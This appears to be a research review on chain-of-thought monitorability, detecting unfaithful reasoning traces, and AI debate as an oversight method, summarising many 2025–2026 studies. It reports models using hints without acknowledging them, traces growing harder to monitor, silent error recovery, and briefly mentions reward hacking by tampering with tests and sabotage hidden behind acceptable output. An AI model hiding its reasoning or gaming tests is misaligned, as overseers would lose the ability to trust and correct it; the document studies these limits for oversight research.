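Emmons and colleagues tested this idea only on Gemini models, using hints that the models had to calculate. Dhoot and colleagues repeated the test on their eleven models and mostly confirmed the result. For most of the eleven, the rate of following a complex hint without acknowledging it fell to roughly chance. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but almost always acknowledged them. The largest exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 points above chance, though it was given a different kind of complex hint from the other models. The experiment can't distinguish a model that is unable to decode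 a hint from one that is less willing to use it after reasoning about it openly.

The same task can require written reasoning from one model and not from another. Most of the models needed to write out their working to decode a hint based on multiplying large numbers, but doing so improved Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 points. Dhoot and colleagues therefore say that developers must make a separate case for monitoring each model. They also found that models often wrote out their use of a hint when they could have decoded it silently. This is encouraging for now, but models could stop doing this if training penalised what their traces revealed.

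The necessity argument has a larger gap, because a model that needs to write to reach an answer may not need to mention everything that influenced it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this with hard problems such as medical diagnosis. They counted the trace as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without it. They removed one fact about the patient and measured how much less often the model reached the correct diagnosis.

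Suppose the model is right 50% of the time when the prompt gives the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't. At least a fifth of the correct answers in the first condition must then have depended on that fact:

(0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.20

In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses with a necessary trace, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but these influences were almost never stated in the traces.

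Bürger and colleagues reconcile this with the earlier results by distinguishing reasoning the model has to write out from reasoning it can do without writing. A model might have to write out unit conversions to reach a diagnosis, yet take account of a patient's age in a single pass. Age might instead slightly bias many steps, none of which is about age. But if the model has to calculate a hint, it must spend many consecutive passes on the hint itself. The researchers expect traces to become reliable in such cases, provided training hasn't taught the model to hide or garble its reasoning.

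Their finding depends on the assumption that a trace should mention any influence of this size. A doctor might also use a patient's sex in a diagnosis without explaining why, and few people would call the doctor's account misleading. The result is more worrying for influences that a model has no legitimate reason to use.

In planning puzzles too, written reasoning can be necessary for solving the problem but a poor record of the decision. In a study by Li, Yang and colleagues, five of the models solved almost none of these puzzles without written reasoning and more than 94% with it. Yet the internal and written signals matched at fewer than 35% of the steps.

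The strongest models may also have less need to write out their reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded". OpenAI also reported that the model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as more challenging to monitor than before, but still found its reasoning legible and informative. As models complete more tasks without a chain of thought, the necessity argument applies to less of what they do.

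### Can a critic prove unfaithfulness from the text?

FaithCoT-Bench, by Shen and colleagues, tests whether someone can identify individual traces as unfaithful. It contains more than 1,000 traces from four models, on questions about logic, general facts, mathematics and biology. Two annotators labelled each trace and discussed their disagreements. They relied on visible signs that the argument justified an answer chosen in advance or that its steps had gaps, contradictions or irrelevant material.

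This makes the labels weak evidence about what happened inside the model. About 58% of the traces labelled unfaithful were in the group with broken reasoning, and the most common sign was a skipped step. A contradiction makes a trace invalid, but not necessarily unfaithful. A rationalisation with no visible flaw would probably pass as faithful. A detector that matches these labels has therefore learned to reproduce careful readers' judgements, which may be wrong.

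Even agreeing with them was difficult. The best method overall was to ask a language model to judge the faithfulness of the whole trace. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, ranged from 41.6 to 79.2 depending on the subject and the model that wrote the trace.

In July 2026 Angdembay and colleagues audited methods for detecting unfaithful traces. They measured how often a detector gives a random unfaithful trace a higher suspicion score than a random faithful one. Guessing would achieve 50%. Treating wrong answers as suspicious achieved about 70%, and none of the automatic metrics they tested did better. In the released data, 69% of the traces labelled unfaithful had wrong answers, so a metric could appear to detect unfaithfulness when it was mostly detecting mistakes. The annotators may also have known which answers were wrong, which would have encouraged them to label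 those traces unfaithful.

A language model acting as the judge did better, at 78%. It reached 83% on traces with correct answers but only 68% on those with wrong ones. Accuracy at this level could help decide which traces to examine more closely, but it is far too low to prove an accusation about any single trace.

A common metric treats a trace as more faithful if deleting steps changes the model's confidence in its answer, but traces that people labelled faithful tended to get lower scores. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can solve it again when a step is missing. A capable model could therefore fail to meet a definition of faithfulness that requires the answer to depend on the written steps, such as Jia and colleagues', because it has more than one way to reach the answer.

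Changing the prompt gives better evidence, but one comparison is not enough. Angdembay and colleagues collected cases where a model's answer changed from wrong to right when a hint was added, though the trace never mentioned the hint. When they asked the same questions again without the hint, the model solved 59% of them, so many of the original changes could have been chance.

A critic would need to run the prompt many times with a hint and many times without it. If the hint raised the rate of a particular answer from 10% to 90%, then by the calculation that Bürger and colleagues use, it influenced at least 89% of those answers. The judge could then be fairly confident that the hint influenced any given one of them, but wouldn't have proof.

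Angdembay and colleagues also looked for evidence in the internal states of two open models, using simple classifiers called probes. Among Llama 3.1 8B's traces with wrong answers, a probe could partly separate faithful from unfaithful ones, which the text-based metrics had failed to do. The probe's scores were almost unrelated to the language model judge's, and combining the two improved detection slightly. In Qwen2.5 7B, however, the probe worked only on traces with correct answers. Probes trained on correct-answer traces also failed on wrong-answer ones, and vice versa, so the researchers found no single internal signal of unfaithfulness.

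A more elaborate detector, CIE-Scorer, maps how information flows through the network as it processes each sentence and compares that map with the written argument. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, report that it beat every method they compared it with on FaithCoT-Bench. They left out the benchmark's best text-only judge, which had scored 77.7 on Llama's logic traces against CIE-Scorer's 60.8. CIE-Scorer beat that judge on the other three subjects by 0.5 to 5 points. Although it examines the model's internals, it was trained to match the labels of annotators who saw only the text. Both CIE-Scorer and the probes need the model's weights, which an outside critic of a hosted model doesn't have.

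## What does refuting a step prove?

If a model writes that 6 × 4 is 26 while calculating a total price, a critic can prove that step wrong. The judge usually wants to know something else, such as whether the total is right or how the model arrived at it. A false step is only indirect evidence about either, and a critic can win an argument over a step that didn't affect the answer.

### Validity and consequence

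What a successful critique establishes depends on whether the step is valid and whether it is consequential for the model's answer.

| | Consequential step | Inconsequential step |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid step | The model relied on a mistake. Its answer is probably wrong, but it may be right by luck. | The text contains a mistake, which says little about the answer. |
| Valid step | The critic can refute the step only by misleading the judge, and a sound answer then loses support it deserves. | The critic can't honestly refute the step but may be able to show that the model didn't need it. This makes the trace a worse explanation and leaves the answer as it was. |

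If a model pricing the six tickets writes 6 × 4 = 26 and uses that result to reach £86, refuting the multiplication also refutes the answer. The model might instead make the same error and then copy the correct total, £84, from the note in the prompt. The critic would still be right about the multiplication, but a judge who rejected the answer because of it would be wrong.

An answer can be correct even when the main argument for it contains a mistake. Yeadon and colleagues used a physics question that asked how many values in a certain spectrum lie below 14. The model claimed that every value except zero occurs exactly twice, counted zero and one such pair, and answered three. The supposed pair is actually two different values, about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so three is correct. If the question had asked about values below 11.8, the same argument would have given a wrong count.

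A judge can often tell from the text that a step is invalid. Telling whether the step matters is much harder, partly because "the answer depends on this step" has two meanings. It can mean that the written argument needs the step, which a careful reader can check, or that the model would have answered differently without it, which is a fact about the model.

### From a proven error to a wrong answer

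The physics study's counts show how far a proven error should move a judge who cares only about the answer. Of the 237 solutions, 83 had wrong answers, so before any criticism the chance that a given answer is wrong is 35%. All 83 contained an error, and so did 24 of the 154 solutions with correct answers. If a perfect error finder proves that a solution contains an error, the solution must be one of these 107, and the chance that its answer is wrong becomes

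83 / (83 + 24) ≈ 0.78

The proof therefore raises the probability that the answer is wrong from 35% to 78%, so the answer could still be correct. If the perfect error finder reports no error, the answer in this sample must be correct, because the other 130 solutions all had correct answers.

The 78% may be too high. The people and models that labelled the errors had the official answers, and Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made subtle errors behind correct answers easier to miss. Counting any missed errors of this kind would lower the figure.

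The figure also depends on how often the model answers correctly. Suppose a better model answers 95% of questions correctly, and 16% of its correct solutions contain an error, as in the physics study. Out of 1,000 solutions, 50 would have wrong answers and about 150 would have correct answers despite an error. A proven error would mean only a 25% chance that the answer was wrong. As models become more accurate, a larger share of the errors critics prove will be in solutions with correct answers, unless errors in those solutions also become rarer.

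Real critics also object to sound solutions. The eight critics in the physics study, working without the official answer, flagged an average of 62% of the faulty solutions and 34% of the sound ones. At those rates, a critic would object to about 111 of the 237 solutions, and a little under half of those would have wrong answers. Claude Fable 5 did much better: it objected to 82 solutions, and its catch rate on wrong answers implies that roughly 80% of those had wrong answers. That share is about the same as the perfect error finder's, even though Fable 5 missed about a quarter of the faulty solutions. The errors it missed were more often in solutions with correct answers, so missing them did little harm to its verdicts on the answers.

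A critic's rating of how serious an error is can also help show whether the answer is wrong. *Reasoning Jury* split one model's traces on a 2026 mathematics competition by whether the answer was correct. The models acting as jurors found an average of 0.99 defects per trace when the answer was correct and 4.86 when it was wrong. For defects they rated fatal, the averages were 0.17 and 2.31.

The model answered 80% of the problems correctly. If the traces had the same mix of right and wrong answers, about 55% of all defects and about 77% of fatal defects were in traces with wrong answers. A fatal defect is thus much better evidence that the answer is wrong than an ordinary defect is. Some of this advantage may be circular, though, because a juror that has worked out that the answer is wrong has a reason to label any defect it finds as fatal.

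### Errors that lead nowhere

Raw traces contain many more harmless errors than finished solutions do, because models try ideas and drop them. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) turns traces into graphs that link each step to the earlier steps it draws on. Following the links forward from an error shows whether the written argument for the answer depends on the error.

In traces from three open reasoning models, 79.6% of the erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer. Another 14.4% contributed to a wrong answer, and 6.0% contributed to a correct one. If a critic refuted one of these errors at random, the chance that it had contributed to a wrong answer would be about one in seven. If the critic could choose only among errors that the final argument uses, the chance would be about 70%.

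These figures come from automatic labelling and are only approximate. Gemini models divided the traces, drew the links and judged which steps were valid. On hand-labelled traces, the model that drew the links scored 0.646 out of 1 for finding and classifying them. Any missed link between an error and the answer would make the error look unused.

Some of the false statements in a trace are deliberate. In a proof by contradiction, a model assumes something false to derive an absurdity from it, so a critic who refutes the assumption supports the proof's conclusion. The graphs contained 161 patterns of this kind. Models also corrected themselves midway. When a model explicitly replaced an earlier statement, the share of valid statements rose from 64% to 84%, and the replacements were more likely than the originals to lead to a correct final answer.

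The same problem affects systems that score solutions. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared outcome evaluators, which judge a whole solution, with process evaluators, which judge each step given the ones before it. A solution that the process evaluators approved was more likely to have a correct answer, but they also rejected more solutions whose answers were correct.

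To find out why, the researchers examined 90 solutions that had correct answers but contained a step the process evaluator had flagged. The flagged step was a real error in 44.4% of the solutions. Of all 90 solutions, 35.6% never corrected the error and 8.9% explicitly corrected it. One solution found where two circles cross and then wrongly rejected the origin as a crossing point, yet it still gave the correct slope for the line through both points.

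The other 55.6% were false alarms. The evaluator had flagged correct reasoning, sentences that only stated a plan or repeated the question, or fragments of badly split text. It was a small model with seven billion parameters, so a current critic would probably raise fewer false alarms. The real errors are a more lasting problem, because even a perfect critic would flag them, although the answers were correct.

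Step scores were most useful for breaking ties. The researchers generated eight solutions to each problem and had an evaluator choose one. With the larger evaluator, accuracy was 51.1% when it scored whole solutions, 50.3% when it scored steps and 52.0% when it averaged the two scores. The differences are small, but the best mixtures gave more weight to the whole-solution score. It worked almost as well to discard every solution that the outcome evaluator doubted and then use step scores to choose among the rest. A judge could likewise give objections more weight when choosing between answers that otherwise look equally good.

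### Measuring what a step does

Links in a written argument don't show which steps influenced the model's later predictions. Lee and colleagues compared their graphs with a measure of causal influence between steps. They hid one step from the model and recorded how its predictions for a later step changed. For the traces they examined, this measure predicted the written links no better than assuming that each step depends on the few steps just before it.

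A more direct approach is to let the model continue from different points in its trace and see where it ends up. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step's importance this way, using a quantity from reinforcement learning called advantage:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *s* is the prompt and everything the model has written so far, and *a* is the next step. *V*(*s*) is the probability that the model reaches its original final answer if it continues from *s*. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the same probability once the model has also written *a*. The difference is how much the step raised or lowered that probability.

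The text doesn't show these probabilities, so the researchers estimate them. At every step, they stop the trace, let the model continue 50 times, and count how many continuations reach the original answer. A 300-step trace requires 15,000 continuations.

In one competition geometry problem, the model twice stopped to check its work. The earlier check began "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup." In the later one, the model asked whether the mistake was in the coordinates of point A. A reader would have little reason to think one mattered more than the other. The earlier check didn't change the probability of the final answer. The later check uncovered a wrong sign in the point's position and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

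With fifty continuations from each point, comparing two neighbouring points would reliably detect only differences of about 0.28 or more. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take nearly 400 from each. The researchers therefore assume that the probability stays level for a while and then jumps, which lets them pool the results from neighbouring steps. They call a step consequential if they can locate a jump at exactly that step and are at least 95% confident that the jump is larger than 0.1.

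By this standard, consequential steps are rare. They made up about 2% of steps in the main results, which use Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with its thinking mode off. With thinking on, the share was about 0.5%. Many traces on easy problems had no consequential step, while traces on the hardest competition problems almost always had at least one.

Better performance also came mostly from answers that were likely from the start. With thinking on, the share of responses in which the correct answer was the likeliest outcome before the first step and remained so throughout rose from 24% to 61%. Refuting a step in such a trace can't reveal where the model went right or wrong, because there was no such point. The thinking model was committed to its wrong answer from the start in only 12% of cases, but it more often drifted there gradually than in one jump, so there might still be no single step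 that caused the error.

A hint in the prompt can have a similar effect. Du and colleagues asked the thinking model whether the writers of 100 personal stories had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained a consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong, the share fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time. A critic could have disputed the moral arguments in those responses without addressing the hint, which had decided most of the answers.

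### When a habitual mistake has no advantage

A step with low advantage can still matter. Suppose a model nearly always writes 6 × 4 = 26 when it reaches that point in the ticket problem. It was already likely to answer £86 before it wrote the step, so writing the step barely changes that probability, but correcting the step would change the answer.

Du and colleagues derive a formula for the difference between writing a step and writing any other step in its place:

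*A*(*s*, *a*) / (1 − *π*)

where *π* is the probability that the model writes that particular step at that point. If the model writes 26 in 98% of continuations, always reaches £86 when it does and never reaches it otherwise, then *V* = 0.98 and *Q* = 1. The advantage is only 0.02, well below the threshold for a consequential step. But dividing by 0.02 gives 1, which means that replacing the step would change the answer every time.

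The researchers consider it correct for a predictable step to score zero, since it adds nothing to what one could already predict about the model. But a predictable mistake matters to a judge as much as a random slip, and perhaps more, because the model will probably repeat it. Such a mistake belongs with the consequential steps in the table above. Finding it requires replacing the step and letting the model continue, because resampling alone would produce almost no alternatives to compare.

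### Can a critic tell which steps mattered?

Most critics have only the text. To find out how much critics can learn from it, Du and colleagues asked language models to rate how far each step had moved the model towards its final answer. These judges saw the question, the correct answer, the whole response and the step they were rating. The researchers also used the resampling results to train critics for this task.

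They scored both by how well they ranked the consequential steps above the others. A random ranking would score about 0.02, the share of steps that are consequential. Even a perfect critic couldn't score 1, because the labels come from noisy estimates. To estimate a realistic maximum, or noise ceiling, they used half of the continuations to predict the labels derived from the other half, which gave scores of around 0.6.

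Without special training, larger judges beat the random baseline, but even the best scored only a ninth of the ceiling on problems from the same sources as the critics' training data and a sixth on problems from a different competition. Training helped a lot when the final answer was wrong and much less when it was right:

| Response | Random ranking | Trained critics | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
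| Wrong answer | about 0.02 | 0.18–0.32 | about 0.6 |
| Correct answer | about 0.02 | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |

The critics were better when they named only the steps they were surest about. On the familiar problems, among the top 0.5% of steps in responses with wrong answers, 55% to 60% were consequential, which is close to the ceiling. In responses with correct answers, only 8% to 16% of the top 0.5% were consequential, against a ceiling of 72%.

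Critics mostly need to find the decisive step when the answer is wrong. In many wrong responses, that step was the one where the model stated its final answer. It is easy to pick out, which the researchers suggest may account for part of the gap between wrong and correct responses. But identifying it tells the judge little about what went wrong earlier, which limits how encouraging the gap is for debate.

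Their other measure is more relevant to a judge who wants to know whether the answer is right. It measures how much each step changed the probability of reaching the correct answer, rather than the model's final answer. The trained critics did worse on it, scoring 0.028 to 0.092 against a ceiling of 0.60 on the familiar problems. Their advantage on wrong responses disappeared once the researchers accounted for how rare consequential steps were.

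The largest judge had 32 billion parameters, and all the traces came from small models working on mathematics. A leading model might estimate a step's importance from the text more accurately. But on correct responses, larger trained critics did little better than smaller ones, which suggests that the text may not contain much information about importance.

### Nonsense that ends in the right answer

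*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, covers tests with code and logic puzzles and also describes pilot debates on olympiad mathematics. In those pilots, the judge had to rule only on the final answer, and illogical intermediate reasoning often led to a correct one. A critic could therefore be right about the reasoning and still lead the judge to the wrong verdict.

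The models might have memorised the answers, so the researchers collected olympiad problems released in the previous few months. The models still reached correct answers through nonsensical steps. The researchers concluded that the models, most obviously Qwen, were "laundering reasoning", and that refuting a model's steps does not show that its answer is wrong. They think this undermines debate as a way to supervise final answers in mathematics. They plan to have judges grade solutions against a rubric instead, so that each item is a claim a critic can dispute directly.

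The proposal is sensible, but the conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Elasky and colleagues don't report how often the nonsense occurred, or how often it accompanied wrong answers. If it was equally common with right and wrong answers, refuting it would tell us nothing about whether an answer was right. In the physics study, errors were far more common in solutions with wrong answers, so the connection was weaker than one might hope but still substantial. Kenton and colleagues also trained a model with debates over final answers to competition problems and got a small improvement in accuracy. A model can't have memorised the answers to new problems, but it could still guess from similar ones, or work out the answer properly and then explain it badly.

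A model can also recover from a mistake without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into a model's trace and let the model continue. In one case the error spread through the working and the trace concluded that the answer was $20, but the final answer given to the user was $18, which was correct.

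Three models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 most often recovered silently from a planted error, giving the correct answer after a trace with a wrong conclusion. They did this in 55% to 78% of cases on grade-school problems and 41% to 59% on harder ones. They explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of the grade-school cases. Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected it far more often, but still recovered silently in 20% of the grade-school cases and 11% of the harder ones.

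The researchers tested whether the models were remembering the answers or ignoring their traces. The models still recovered on new, unpublished problems, when they could no longer see the question, and when they had to begin their answers with the words "Based on my thinking above". The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished runs with a silent recovery from ordinary runs. Strengthening this pattern made the models better at finding errors in other solutions, and weakening it made them worse. This suggests that a model can register a mistake without mentioning it in its trace.

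A critic of one of these traces could prove that a step was false and that the mistake made the trace's conclusion wrong, but the model's answer would still be right. The judge would have to check whether the trace's conclusion matches the answer before giving the refutation any weight.

Silent recovery is much rarer when nobody has planted an error. At most 1.9% of ordinary traces reached a wrong conclusion followed by a correct answer. That figure is low partly because most ordinary traces have no wrong conclusion to recover from. Among traces with wrong conclusions, the models recovered in up to 11% of cases. The comparison with planted errors is also uneven, because a planted error often spoils a problem the model could otherwise solve, while a model's own errors tend to occur on problems it finds hard. In ordinary use, then, a critic who refutes a trace's conclusion has usually refuted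 the answer too, but refuting an intermediate step shows much less.

### When the step matters anyway

Refuting the argument for an answer removes a reason to believe the answer, even if it doesn't show that the answer is false. If the judge accepted a diagnosis only because of an argument that the critic then refutes, the judge should go back to what it believed before reading that argument. If the debate allows only the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect", the judge must either reject an answer that may be true or accept one that nobody has justified.

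In some tasks, the reasoning is what people want from the model. A proof with a false step is a bad proof, even if the theorem is true. People may also reuse parts of a solution that its answer didn't need, and some of the physics solutions included false supplementary claims of this kind.

A method that gets the right answer by luck can also fail on other questions. The model that assumed the values in the spectrum came in exact pairs got its count right because of where the question happened to set its cutoff. Someone deciding whether to trust the model with further questions should care more about that assumption than about the correct count.

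Yeadon and colleagues point out that reward hacking and deliberate sabotage can both hide a bad process behind an acceptable output. For example, a model's code might pass every test because the model interfered with the tests. A critic who exposes that step has shown something important about the model, even if the code works. The errors in the physics study were ordinary mistakes, so we can't use the 78% to judge what an exposed step would mean in a trace from a model that was trying to deceive the judge.

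## When does a critic's objection help the judge?

A critic's objection can be correct and still not help the judge, who may have already seen the problem or may misunderstand the objection. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested when critics make a weaker judge more accurate, using programming problems and logic puzzles whose solutions a computer can check.

### What a critic added on code and puzzles

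In their game, a proposer writes a solution, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it and explains why. The two then exchange speeches, and a weaker judge reads everything and rules on whether the solution is correct. The consultancy condition leaves out the critic. The judge always sees the whole problem and solution, whereas the judges in Khan's experiment couldn't read the story.

The researchers used 976 competition programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a solver works out a rule from example grids of coloured cells and applies it to a new grid. They scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for identifying correct solutions and wrong ones. If 61% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves every solution is right 61% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

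| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
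| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points of macro-F1 on the first three pairings. It made no detectable difference on the other two, although the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about three to five points. The three gains were smaller in accuracy, at 7.6 to 10.9 points. Elasky and colleagues released the accuracy figures after a reader asked whether macro-F1 favoured debate.

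Much of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. With the larger Qwen pairing, the judge approved a wrong solution on 16.0% of problems after consultancy and 8.7% after debate. It rejected a correct solution on about 3.5% of problems after either one. If the verdicts serve as rewards, approving wrong solutions teaches a model to produce more of them. Critics also helped by agreeing with correct solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected a correct solution on 21.0% of the puzzles when it saw only the solution, and on 0.8% when it also saw a single message from the critic.

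A critic that is free to agree has less reason to quibble than Bob did in DeepMind's debate training. The same reader objected that this arrangement was closer to a "scaffolded grader" than to adversarial debate, and the researchers accepted that it wasn't adversarial. Their results are stronger evidence about the value of a second opinion than about critics that are trying to win.

### The critic has to be better than the judge

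To explain why debate helped in only some pairings, Elasky and colleagues compared each critic's verdicts with those of a judge that saw only the solution. The critic was more accurate than the judge in the three pairings where debate helped. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic was slightly less accurate than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was more accurate by less than one point, so the judge had almost nothing to gain from the critic's objections.

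Other measures of ability don't predict the results as well. Every critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including the two that didn't help. The gap in problem-solving skill between debater and judge doesn't explain the difference either, because it was nearly the same in both cases. The larger Qwen debater solved 73.7% of the programming problems and its judge 65.2%, a gap of 8.5 points, while the gpt-oss debater solved 67.7% and its judge 59.0%, a gap of 8.7 points.

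The researchers also kept the larger Qwen pairing's transcripts and replaced only the judge, with the 122-billion-parameter model that had played the proposer and the critic. The new judge scored 0.805 after consultancy, up from 0.692, but its score after debate barely changed. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. This is better evidence than the comparison between pairings, which differ in many ways.

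Some of the original 14-point gain from debate came from the judge's instructions, which told it to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test of the solution. Without those instructions, the smaller judge did better after consultancy than it had with them, and the gain from debate halved to 7.3 points, which the researchers treat as the more robust estimate for this pairing. With the larger judge and the simpler instructions, the gain was 1.9 points and could have been due to chance. The researchers didn't repeat this check on the puzzles, so the gains there may also depend partly on how the instructions were worded.

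The extra computation that debate uses doesn't seem to explain its advantage over consultancy on code. Giving the judge a second consultant, with its own solution and defence, produced no reliable gain for the larger Qwen pairing and worsened results for the smaller one.

### The judge has to check the objection

The judge may also be unable to tell a good objection from a bad one when the critic knows more than the judge does. Elasky and colleagues argue that the judge must treat an objection as a claim to verify, not as testimony to summarise.

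In one programming problem, the task is to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, or to report that no such tree exists. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, because the root's subtree has size *n* and the other *n* − 1 nodes each have a subtree of size 1 when they all hang directly from the root. The proposer's program rejected only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge worked through the problem's examples and one trivial case, and approved the program.

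Here the critic's objection led the judge to a small test it could carry out. The critic pointed out the correct minimum, and the judge derived it independently. The judge then tried a case that neither debater had used, with three nodes and a requested total of 3. The program built a tree with a total of 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the judge correctly rejected the program.

The gpt-oss judge ignored an equally simple test. The proposer's program sets *m* to 1, doubles it while it is less than *n*, and prints 4*m*. When *n* = 0, the program prints 4 without doubling *m*, but the correct answer is 1. The critic identified this case, although it wrongly said that the program would print 0. The judge replied with a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for *n* = 0 and printed 1. The program has no such rule, but the judge approved it with 99% confidence.

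To see how common this was, the researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict and record whether the judge had checked anything itself. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges did their own checking at least 88% of the time in both consultancy and full debate. For the gpt-oss judge, the rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and for the smallest Qwen judge it fell from 67% to 53%. No person audited these labels, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large for a few doubtful labels to explain.

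However, a judge that writes out a check may not be relying on it. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. In a June update, Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judges were "likely just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which would explain some of the drop. Still, in the pairings that benefited, the judge's score stayed within three points of the critic's, as one would expect if the judge mostly adopted the critic's verdict.

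The evidence for the two requirements is uneven. Changing the Qwen judge supports the claim that the critic must be better than the judge. No similar comparison isolates the effect of checking, because the judges that checked less also had critics with nothing useful to add. Because they have only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis. They sensibly suggest that developers measure both the critic's advantage over the judge and how much the judge checks before relying on debate, but measuring a critic's accuracy requires some problems with known answers.

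The June update added mathematics and reported that debate beat consultancy on five of eight pairings. One of the new gains was for gpt-oss, which had shown no gain on code. But its judge scored 0.746 after debate and 0.750 when it saw only the solution. Debate beat consultancy in this case because the consultant's unopposed defence had made the judge worse.

### Do replies help?

In these experiments the replies added almost nothing, although Irving's case for debate depends on replies that narrow the dispute. For the three pairings that benefited, judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether they saw one critique or the full debate. On the puzzles with Claude, stopping after one critique cost about $0.76 per problem, compared with $1.55 for a full debate.

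An earlier experiment also found little benefit from replies. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small Llama model to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. They compared debate with three kinds of consultancy:

| What the judge received | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant's case | 68% |
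| A case for each answer, judged separately and then combined | 72% |
| A case for each answer, read side by side | 75% |
| A debate in which each side could answer the other | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between the top and bottom rows came from the judge hearing both sides, without any replies. The last two points may not come from replies either, because Arnesen and colleagues had trained the debaters and the consultants differently. Debates with one speech per side helped the judge as much as debates with two. The researchers couldn't tell whether their debaters were bad at refutation or the judge ignored good refutations.

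The two studies agree less than they seem to. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the critic's first message responds to a visible solution, so a judge who sees only that message has still read a refutation. In one-speech debates like those Arnesen and colleagues ran, neither side responds to anything. The first result suggests one round of criticism may be enough, while the second raises doubt about whether criticism mattered.

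Replies may still be useful in training despite these two results. After practising against an opponent, Arnesen's debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before, and the judge's accuracy rose by four points. Models trained as consultants became more convincing without making the judge more accurate. The possibility of a reply might discourage bad arguments even if replies rarely change the verdict.

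### Human and AI judges

Most of these experiments use a weaker model as the judge, partly because models are cheap. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate helped people but mostly didn't help weaker models. The researchers arranged for about half of the human participants to start with a false belief about the technology being discussed, so that there would be errors for the debate to correct. People's accuracy was almost unchanged by consultancy, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

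Results for AI judges varied by model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debates, while that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could have been chance. When the researchers instructed Claude to hold a false belief, its accuracy was 13.1% before the debate and 8.1% after it.

These figures don't show that people are better judges in general. Without a planted belief, the stronger AI judges already knew most of the answers, so they had less room to improve than the people, who started at 41.3% accuracy. A model told to hold a false belief may just be following the instruction, which makes it a doubtful substitute for a person who is mistaken. Even after a debate, people were wrong about 42% of the time.

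A developer could make better use of human judges by taking their confidence into account. After reading a debate, people judged correctly 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% of the time when they were at least 85% confident. They were that confident in only about a quarter of their judgements. When several people's votes were combined, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and further discussion among the judges didn't help.

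Discussion could do harm when the judges were all copies of one model. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Variety among the judges therefore seems to matter more than their number.

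*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues) reanalyses earlier work that had seemed to show a benefit from a simple oversight method, and warns that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors. The debate format may also be at fault, a possibility that *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines. One likely problem is that debaters have an incentive to persuade the judge, and what persuades may not be true. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this a fundamental tension.

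### When the critic is wrong

Critics in the code and puzzle experiments missed errors more often than they invented them. They approved a wrong solution on 7% to 20% of problems. They objected to a correct solution on fewer than 2% of the puzzles and 3% to 11% of the programming problems.

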